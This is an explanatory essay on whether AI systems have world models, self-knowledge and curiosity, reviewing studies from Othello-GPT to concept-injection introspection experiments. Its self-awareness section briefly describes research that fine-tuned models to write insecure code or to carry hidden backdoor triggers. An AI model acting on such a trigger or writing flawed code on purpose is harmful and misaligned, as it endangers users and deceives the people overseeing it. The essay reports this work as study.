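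It is harder to tell whether a network has a world model if its developers trained it only to predict text. The developers didn't deliberately build one in, so researchers have to look for one.

### Looking inside a network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a world model in Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the board game Othello. In the game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The training transcripts listed only the squares where players had placed discs, such as C5 or D6, and included neither the board nor the rules. Othello-GPT learned to continue a transcript with a plausible next move.

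After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and trained another copy on the rest. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

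They then used a probe, a small separate network that predicts something from the activity inside a larger one, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer of Othello-GPT, compared with 26% at the same layer of an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should change to moves legal on the altered board.

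The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out, judged against the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the alteration and 0.12 with it. In a further thousand cases, the altered board was one that legal play could never produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are particularly good evidence, because the network could not have memorized what follows from a position that never occurs.

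Probes can also miss information that a model contains. Li and colleagues trained the simplest type, which can only add up weighted signals, to label discs as black or white, and it failed on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a simple probe could succeed when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent.

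Othello-GPT's internal board represents the present state of the game, which is only part of a world model under the definition above. But to keep the board accurate, the model had to compute, at least roughly, which discs each move flips.

### Checking behaviour against a street map

A network that has learned a world model should also behave as if there were one consistent world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained networks on sequences of directions between a starting point and a destination, such as "north, east, east". Some networks were trained only on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some on routes that wandered at random.

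All the networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. The next turn they predicted was almost always legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues argued that producing legal next moves is a weak test of world-modelling. Consider a version of Connect 4 with columns a thousand discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

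Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. Two taxis at the same junction with the same destination have the same onward routes available, even if they arrived by different routes. The compression score measures how often the network treats the two alike. Taxis at different junctions have different onward routes available, and distinction recall measures how many of these differences the network recognizes. A perfect map would score 1 on both. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

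| Routes in training | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Even the network trained on random routes lacked a coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets implied by its directions, some had impossible orientations and others needed flyovers across the rest of the city. They then drew a second map from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

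Training data probably explains much of the difference between the networks. A network trained only on the shortest routes gets little practice at recovering from a wrong turn. The network trained on random routes also had the most data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. But quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained with altered street lengths had 31 million routes and did no better than the shortest-route network.

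The Othello networks showed the same pattern. The one trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games, a far smaller set, did badly. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

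### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

A network trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. When it was then given a few examples of the force on each planet, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. A system that already relied on Newton's law of gravitation should have needed only a few examples, because under that law the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

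Vafa and colleagues also searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One involved a single mass and ignored distance. When they gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

In a smaller version of the test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the coordinates of an orbiting planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. They were not told that the values were forces, and they mostly did poorly. All three could have recited Newton's law, so they struggled to recognize that it applied.

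The team's work on Othello suggests that the networks instead learn as much of the board as they need to predict moves. When the team trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the right one. What it had learned was still useful for other tasks. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

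In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

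Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added small random errors during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. It then predicted orbits well and had learned Kepler's model, since a probe could read the dimensions of each ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly. When they limited the network to the last two positions, which are enough to work out a planet's speed and direction, it learned a model closer to Newton's, and a probe could read the gravitational force almost perfectly.

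The network with the longer memory made better long-range predictions, even though it represented the forces less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and that a system should also discover the mechanism. That is a reasonable standard for an artificial scientist but too strict for a minimal criterion, since people could catch a ball long before Newton. Knowing the mechanism does matter when something interferes with the system. If a rocket pushed a planet, someone who knew the law of force could calculate the new orbit immediately, while someone who only fitted ellipses would first have to watch the planet for a while.

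### Exploring an unfamiliar world

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks were trained on vast numbers of examples from their worlds. People often have to learn from a few minutes of trying things out, as when they cook in someone else's kitchen. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed WorldTest to measure this ability. They applied it to AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like growing plants or building sandcastles.

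The player first explores a world without any goal or score, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. When the player is ready, it moves on to one of three tasks:

- **Prediction:** The player watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing part of the final frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** One of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to identify when.
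- **Planning:** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The player knows in advance which kind of task is coming but not its details. A player who had only learned to score points in the original world would therefore be poorly prepared.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People beat every model in every world and on all three kinds of task. Using a more expensive model helped in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

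The models also explored differently from people. Resetting the world and waiting to see what happens each made up about an eighth of the different actions people used. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a scientist repeats an experiment to see whether the result was a fluke. The models did this much less. In the prediction task, they sometimes noticed that new evidence contradicted a rule they had learned but kept relying on the rule.

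The human score was a demanding comparison. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score from about 20 attempts at each problem, to exclude people who weren't trying. Each model had only one attempt. People also saw a moving picture, while the models read grids of colour names. These differences make the size of the gap hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the models so rarely reset the world.

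Models have also improved a lot since then. In ARC-AGI-3, which like AutumnBench requires players to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic models of the games for itself. The AutumnBench results are therefore good evidence about the models of 2025 but not those of late 2026.

### A proof that general agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned how its environment behaves, even if nobody built a world model into it. Such an agent cannot work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently just by responding to what it senses.

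The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

The agent has to accept goals made up of subgoals in a fixed order, such as "reach the charger, then the door", as well as choices between such sequences. The largest number of subgoals in a sequence is n. If the agent's failure rate is δ (delta), its chance of achieving any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

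Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability in its environment. If the true probability is P, the error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The idea of the proof is to learn what the agent knows by offering it bets. Suppose we want to know how often the robot on the slippery floor succeeds when it tries to go up from the bottom left tile. We let it choose between two goals. Both require it to try the move 50 times, but one requires at most 30 successes and the other requires more than 30. It shows its choice by its first action, going left for one goal and right for the other.

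We then repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 30. A perfect agent will bet on "more than" for every number up to 39 and on "at most" for 40 and above, because a move that works 80% of the time typically succeeds 40 times in 50. Dividing 40 by 50 gives the probability, 0.8, and we don't have to look inside the robot or watch it try the move.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, which makes the estimate less precise. In this example, each try counts as two subgoals, one for making the attempt and one for its result. The opening action adds one more, so 50 tries make 101 subgoals. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.06 with 50 tries and about 0.02 with 500. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

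The theorem also clarifies how a world model differs from a table of good moves. A table for a single charger contains little information about how slippery the floor is, but a policy that works for all of these long goals contains enough to reconstruct the floor's transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the proof's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

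The proof doesn't cover agents that only look one step ahead. To choose the best next move, a robot needs to know that going up is more likely to work than going left, but not whether going up works 80% or 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even if it is perfect at one-step goals.

An agent can also satisfy the assumptions without knowing much about rare events. Suppose a move has one chance in a thousand of sending the robot two tiles instead of one. With 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula allows an error of nearly 0.005, about five times the actual probability. An error that large is serious if the rare event is dangerous.

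*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Neither theorem shows that an agent consults its world model when it plans. The information is present in its choices, but the agent might not use it in any other way. The theorems also don't show that a particular language model has a world model, because that would first require showing that it succeeds at enough long goals. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would not qualify, since it couldn't handle a few detours.

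### Text and the world

Some critics hold that language models model text rather than the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. *What General Intelligence Requires* raises a related concern about symbol grounding, the question of whether a system's symbols connect to anything except other symbols.

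Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a text predictor can model something beyond its text. Its training data contained only the names of squares, but it developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves, because representing the board helps to predict the text. Similarly, someone reading a witness's account of a car crash can better guess what comes next if they can picture the crash.

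The taxi and orbit experiments show that this doesn't always happen. A network can predict its training data very well with a patchwork of shortcuts whose gaps appear when the task changes. A more defensible criticism is therefore that predicting text doesn't guarantee a good world model. Whether a particular model has one must be judged subject by subject, and fluent answers aren't enough evidence.

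The criticism also applies less to agents than to text predictors. When a coding agent runs a program and reads the error message, that text is a consequence of what the agent did. An agent that learns to predict such messages is learning about the computer it works on, just as a pilot flying through cloud learns about the aeroplane from its instruments. Defenders of symbol grounding can reply that this covers only a small part of the world, and that a model may still know about cups and stairs only from descriptions. But a minimal criterion doesn't require a system to model everything, and a person who has only read about the Moon can still predict that a hammer dropped there will fall.

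### What would count as a pass

In a test of world-modelling, a system should explore an unfamiliar environment and then predict the results of actions, including some it has not tried. To pass, it should clearly beat simple guesses, such as that nothing will change. Its predictions should also agree when it reaches the same state by different routes, and it should be able to use them to pursue a new goal without further training. It wouldn't have to match the best human players or discover the laws of physics.

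The shop-bought chess computer hasn't learned a model, because its programmers supplied the rules. Othello-GPT did learn one, though only of Othello. V-JEPA 2 is a stronger candidate because it can plan with familiar kinds of objects in unfamiliar places. Genie 2 satisfies the prediction part of the test but needs another system to plan.

The language models of 2025 were clearly weaker than people on AutumnBench, but that doesn't mean they failed to model its worlds at all. The best agents of late 2026 have a good claim to meet this criterion in small, rule-governed environments, because they can work out how an unfamiliar game behaves, write down the rules and use them to plan. It's less clear how well they would do in a workshop or a hospital ward, where there is more to keep track of and mistakes are harder to undo.

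Some of these agents keep their models in notes or program code while their weights stay fixed, which would not meet the standard in *What General Intelligence Requires*. But a test of prediction should mainly check whether the agent corrects its model when events contradict it. A sailor who marks a newly discovered rock on a chart has updated a model of the coast, even if he would forget the rock without the chart.

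## Self-awareness: what a system knows about itself

Machines that act in the world need information about themselves as well as their surroundings, just as a sailor steering between rocks needs to know how deep his boat sits in the water as well as where the rocks are. People often call this self-awareness, but they also use the word for several other things.

A junior doctor on a night shift might know which drug doses she remembers reliably and which she has to look up. She might know that she tends to rush when she is tired, and that she is tired now. She might also know that it is three in the morning and that no senior doctor is in the building. She also consciously feels tired. Her self-awareness therefore includes knowledge of what she knows, her habits, her present internal state and her situation, as well as conscious experience.

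A tester can check all of this except the experience, so the definition used here covers only the four kinds of knowledge.

Some people think the word "self-awareness" loses its meaning if it only requires accurate information about oneself. Discussions of self-awareness often treat it as a kind of experience, as Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) note in *Just aware enough*, and on this view accurate information isn't enough. A chess computer with a low-battery light has accurate information about itself, and might even use it to save the game before the power runs out. But nobody would call the computer self-aware, because it doesn't experience anything when the battery is low. It is also hard to see why adding more warning lights would make it self-aware.

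The battery light also fails for the simpler reason that it reports one fact in one way. Meertens and colleagues exclude thermostats from their own, broader notion of awareness on similar grounds, because a thermostat senses the temperature but cannot adapt its response, cope with different conditions or combine the temperature with other information. A test can require these abilities without mentioning experience, and a criterion for intelligence only needs to consider what self-knowledge allows a system to do. A patient is safer if the doctor looks up a dose she is unsure of, and would be just as safe if a machine did the same without feeling anything.

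There is no agreed test for experience either. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 views of what consciousness requires with 206 possible signs of it, such as having a carbon-based body or solving ARC puzzles. They concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. One feature they looked for was a working model of oneself, so on some theories the abilities below would also be evidence of experience. Readers who think self-awareness requires experience can call these abilities "self-monitoring" instead without changing what the test results mean.

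### Knowing what one knows

Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. It is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework. One way to measure it is calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and gets 45 of them right. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right. This model is perfectly calibrated. If it had been 90% confident in all 100 answers and got the same 75 right, it would have been overconfident by 15 percentage points.

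A system can be well calibrated and still give little indication of which answers are wrong. A model that gives every answer with 75% confidence, and gets 75 out of 100 right, is perfectly calibrated too, but its user can't tell which answers to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For each answer, we subtract the confidence from 1 if the answer was right or from 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The model with two levels of confidence scores 0.165, the model that is always 75% confident scores about 0.188, and the overconfident model scores 0.21.

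The testing company Artificial Analysis checks whether models decline to answer when they don't know, rather than asking how confident they are. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, a fuel made from coal, in particular units. The right answer is 24.8, and a model that answers "25" is partially correct. Models cannot use search tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

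The company calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + questions declined)

It also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The results below are for a version of the test that the company updated in October 2026, and come from its announcements *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the last column ignores partially correct answers.

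| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4% | 11% | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 59% | – |

The 59% is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, not the share of its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar rate, but it gets only about 12% of all the questions wrong because it answers most of them correctly.

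The hallucination rate also depends on how readily a model guesses, so it can change even when the model's self-knowledge does not. The perfectly calibrated model with two levels of confidence shows how large this effect can be. Under the net score, a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining adds nothing. If the model's confidence is p, its expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. It therefore gets its best net score by answering all 100 questions. It will get 75 right and 25 wrong, for a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines the questions on which it is only 60% confident, its net score falls to 40 and its hallucination rate to 9%.

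A low rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model, with a net score of zero, would have come fourth against the 36 they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero.

Gemini 4 Argon's results are still strong evidence of self-knowledge. It declined about half the questions and got 96% of the rest right. If it had declined at random, that would suggest it could answer about 96% of all the questions, but even Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy, got only 79%. Argon must therefore be able to tell, at least roughly, which questions it can't answer. The published rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't settle whether that model can do the same. A tester could find out by making Astra answer the questions it had declined, then checking whether it did worse on them than on the questions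 it chose to answer.

A system can know a lot without knowing its limits. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

### Knowing one's habits

A doctor who knows that she rushes when she is tired has probably noticed it over many shifts or heard it from a colleague. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether a language model could describe a habit that nobody had described to it. They fine-tuned models, training them further on small sets of examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. In one set, the model always took the riskier financial option. In another, it wrote computer code with security flaws.

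The models could afterwards describe the behaviour they had learned. For instance, one that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Some models could also report whether they had a backdoor, a hidden habit that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, but they usually could not identify the trigger. Later work, such as *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), calls this ability behavioural self-awareness.

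The model might correctly describe itself as bold without having learned anything about its own choices. The training may have given it a bolder character, and bold characters in its training data tend to describe themselves as bold. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), makes this explanation less likely. The team trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model choosing a flat might give light three times as much weight as noise. The models reported their weights accurately, even though no familiar character comes with such arbitrary preferences. They may have stored this knowledge during training, as a person remembers being left-handed, rather than observed themselves while choosing.

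Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare it with an outsider's knowledge. If a friend who has watched you for years can predict your choices as well as you can, your predictions may rest on the same evidence as hers. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), models learned to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. They predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data about them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

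The model may have done this by working out its answer and then describing it. If someone asks for the second letter of the word you would choose, you can think of the word and look at its second letter. Singh and colleagues argue that this uses information outsiders lack, but doesn't show that the model observes its own thinking. It is still useful self-knowledge for a minimal criterion, because a system that can work out what it would do can warn people about it.

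### How a self-report can be right without introspection

Introspection is knowing what is going on in one's mind at the moment, and people are worse at it than they think. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that the position had made any difference.

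Language models can give convincing but baseless explanations too, and even a correct report may not come from self-examination. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model may have learned to say so in training, without examining how it works.

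Lindsey therefore requires more than accuracy. The report must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not work out the state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and finish with "love" because that word is now the likeliest. The sentence is true, but the model didn't know it was thinking about love until it said so.

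Researchers have designed controls for these and other explanations:

| How a report might be right without introspection | Control |
|---|---|
| The model repeats something it learned in training | Change the internal state and see whether the report changes |
| It reads its own earlier output | Count only reports that come before the output has given the state away |
| The change to its state makes it say "yes" to everything | Ask unrelated questions to which the answer is no |
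| It works out the answer from the question | See whether a program that has only the question does as well |
| It notices that something is odd, but not what | Include trials in which only the wording is odd |

### Planting a thought in a model

Lindsey's best-known experiment uses a technique called concept injection. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust and recorded its activity just before it answered. Lindsey then subtracted the average activity for many other words, which left a pattern that mostly represented dust, and did the same for a total of 50 randomly selected words.

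Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activity in one layer as the model responded, and in others added nothing. An injection trial counted as a success only if the model said, before mentioning the concept, that it noticed an injected thought, then identified the concept correctly and responded coherently.

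Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent of the nine Claude models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. When Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not say yes more often, so the injections had not just made it more agreeable.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". Strong injections could make it lose track of the question. Its ability to detect injections also depended heavily on the explanation it had received. When Lindsey left this out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

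Lindsey also tested for introspection without asking for it. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity from before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier activity, and not just whether the word made sense. This ability is probably more useful in practice than detecting injections, because an agent often has to distinguish what it decided from what someone else put in its records.

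### Replications and criticisms

Outside researchers cannot inject patterns into Claude, so they have repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected some of the injections and raised no false alarms with the standard prompts.

Macar and colleagues also traced where the ability comes from. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Training another model, OLMo, to imitate good answers didn't help. The ability appeared after OLMo was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

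Later training may also hide the ability, since it trains models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, the detection rate for a fairly weak injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low score may therefore partly reflect a tendency not to report injections.

They also found that, by default, one set of features in the later layers leads the model to answer no. Earlier features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the later ones, which allows the model to answer yes. A largely separate mechanism identifies the concept, so the model can detect that something is there without identifying it, as people do when they have a word on the tip of their tongue.

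The wording of the prompt can have large and inconsistent effects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-72B reached 88.6% accuracy when it also received a document about introspection. A similar document reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Singh and colleagues doubt that these experiments show introspection. An injection both alters the model's state and makes it unusual, so a model that detects only unusualness would get the same score. The researchers therefore added trials without any injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these prompts as injections. Even with "manipulated by the text" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish these prompts from injections.

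They also re-examined experiments in which researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model has to predict the groups from examples. A simple program that had only the words of the sentences did as well as the model, even though the task seems to require looking inward. In a related test, researchers gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly each model held to the correct answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own category correctly 48% of the time, while a program that had only the two names, such as Paris and Rome, was right 55% of the time. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of introspection.

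The criticism of concept injection is less damaging. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal activity, so a model that reports a strange thought is right about its state and wrong only about the cause. People make the same mistake when they have a tune in their head and can't remember whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from. They also couldn't run their test on Claude. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could name an injected concept when asked for their thoughts and copy the sentence they were reading when asked for the text, which suggests they can distinguish their thoughts from the text to some extent.

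The mechanism in Gemma fits Singh's interpretation, because it responds to disturbances in many directions. Whether this counts as introspection depends on how strictly we define the term. A smoke alarm detects burning without representing fire, and a rule that printed "my activity was altered" whenever the numbers got too large could pass a simple detection test. The experiments are good evidence that some models have a little information about their current internal states, but weak evidence that models can examine their own thoughts in any richer sense.

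### Comparing very different systems

These tests all rely on language, so they don't work for a warehouse robot. Meertens and colleagues propose a way to compare awareness across systems as different as a swarm of drones and a network that classifies medical images. They think an evaluation should suit each system's domain, measure several dimensions separately, work for groups as well as individuals, and predict performance by identifying general abilities.

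They suggest five dimensions of awareness. Spatial and temporal awareness concern where things are and how they change. Agentive awareness concerns what the system can do in its surroundings. Metacognitive awareness covers judging its own confidence and deciding when to ask for help. They reserve "self-awareness" for the fifth, a system's monitoring of its own physical state, such as a robot detecting that a wheel has jammed.

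For each dimension, a tester identifies the relevant abilities and designs several tasks for each one. A single success could be luck, so the tester also checks whether the system succeeds repeatedly, copes when conditions get worse and adapts to new situations. The tester then draws up a profile that gives the system a separate level for each dimension.

More awareness doesn't always make a system more efficient. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots that varied how precise the robots' information about box locations was, and whether they could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient. This counts against treating self-awareness as something to maximize, but not against requiring a minimum.

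The framework doesn't set that minimum. Whoever runs the evaluation has to choose the tasks and measures, and the framework's dimensions mainly suit machines with bodies. It is most useful as a reminder that a system can be good at one kind of self-monitoring and very bad at another.

Knowing one's situation draws on several of these dimensions. Mica Endsley, who studied pilots, defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is relevant in one's surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what may change. For a software agent, this could include knowing which tools it has, whether its notes will survive the session, and whether it is working on a live database or a practice copy. Much of this is world-modelling, but the system also needs to know its own place in the world it models, because an agent that knew everything about both databases could still delete the wrong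 one if it didn't know which it was working on.

The mirror test, the most famous test of self-awareness in animals, works poorly on machines. In the test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, a researcher marks an animal's face where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches the mark on its own body. A chatbot has no face to mark. An engineer could program a robot to find the object in the mirror that moves when it moves, and to touch its own body wherever that object has a coloured spot. The robot would pass without knowing anything else about itself. The test also depends on vision, so an animal that recognizes others mainly by smell may fail for reasons unrelated to self-awareness.

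### Which systems pass

To meet a minimal criterion for self-awareness, a system should be able to predict better than chance which questions it can answer, describe some of its own habits accurately, and keep track of basic facts about its situation. It should also use this information, for example by declining to answer or looking something up. It should do so across a range of subjects, so a device that only monitors its own battery level would not qualify.

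The criterion should not require reliable introspection. The shoppers who were wrong about why they had chosen their stockings were obviously intelligent, and many of them could probably have said which capital cities they knew.

Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon clearly pass the test of knowing what they know. Other leading models may pass too, but we can't tell from their hallucination rates whether they fail to recognize their limits or recognize them and guess anyway. The models that Betley and colleagues trained pass the test of knowing their own habits, for the behaviours in the study. Since these results come from different models, they don't show that any one system has both kinds of self-knowledge.

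No model in these experiments could reliably access its current internal states. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about four in five injections even under the best conditions, so users should be cautious when a model explains how it reached an answer.

The Gemini models also had instructions to decline to answer if they were unsure, so their results show only what they can do when asked. To find out whether a model uses its self-knowledge unprompted, testers would have to run the same questions without the instruction.

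## Curiosity: seeking information unasked

A guest looking for salt in a friend's kitchen will open cupboards until they find it. A curious guest might keep opening cupboards afterwards to see what else is there. Both guests explore the kitchen, but only the second looks for more information than the task requires.

Reinforcement-learning researchers express this difference with two kinds of reward. The extrinsic reward comes from the task, such as points in a game. The learner computes the intrinsic reward itself, for example from how badly it predicted what happened. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual way of combining them:

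total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. An agent with a β of zero may still explore, but only if exploring improves its score. With a higher β, it will give up some of its score to find things out.

Babies also give up some reward for information. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon between a baby's foot and a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to move the mobile by kicking. In a later study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, observing the effects of both, although constant kicking would have given them more movement to watch.

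Curiosity requires abilities, such as noticing a gap in one's knowledge and finding a way to fill it. It is also partly a propensity, because a system can have these abilities and never use them unasked.

### Three formulas for curiosity

The simplest intrinsic reward is for prediction error. If the agent gave an outcome the probability P before it happened, the reward is:

−log₂ P

An outcome to which the agent assigned a probability of 1/8 earns a reward of 3 bits, and an outcome it was certain of earns none. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this reward back at least to 1991 work by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

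In the same year, Schmidhuber also proposed a reward for learning progress, meaning how much better the agent can predict an outcome after learning from it:

log₂ P(after learning) − log₂ P(before learning)

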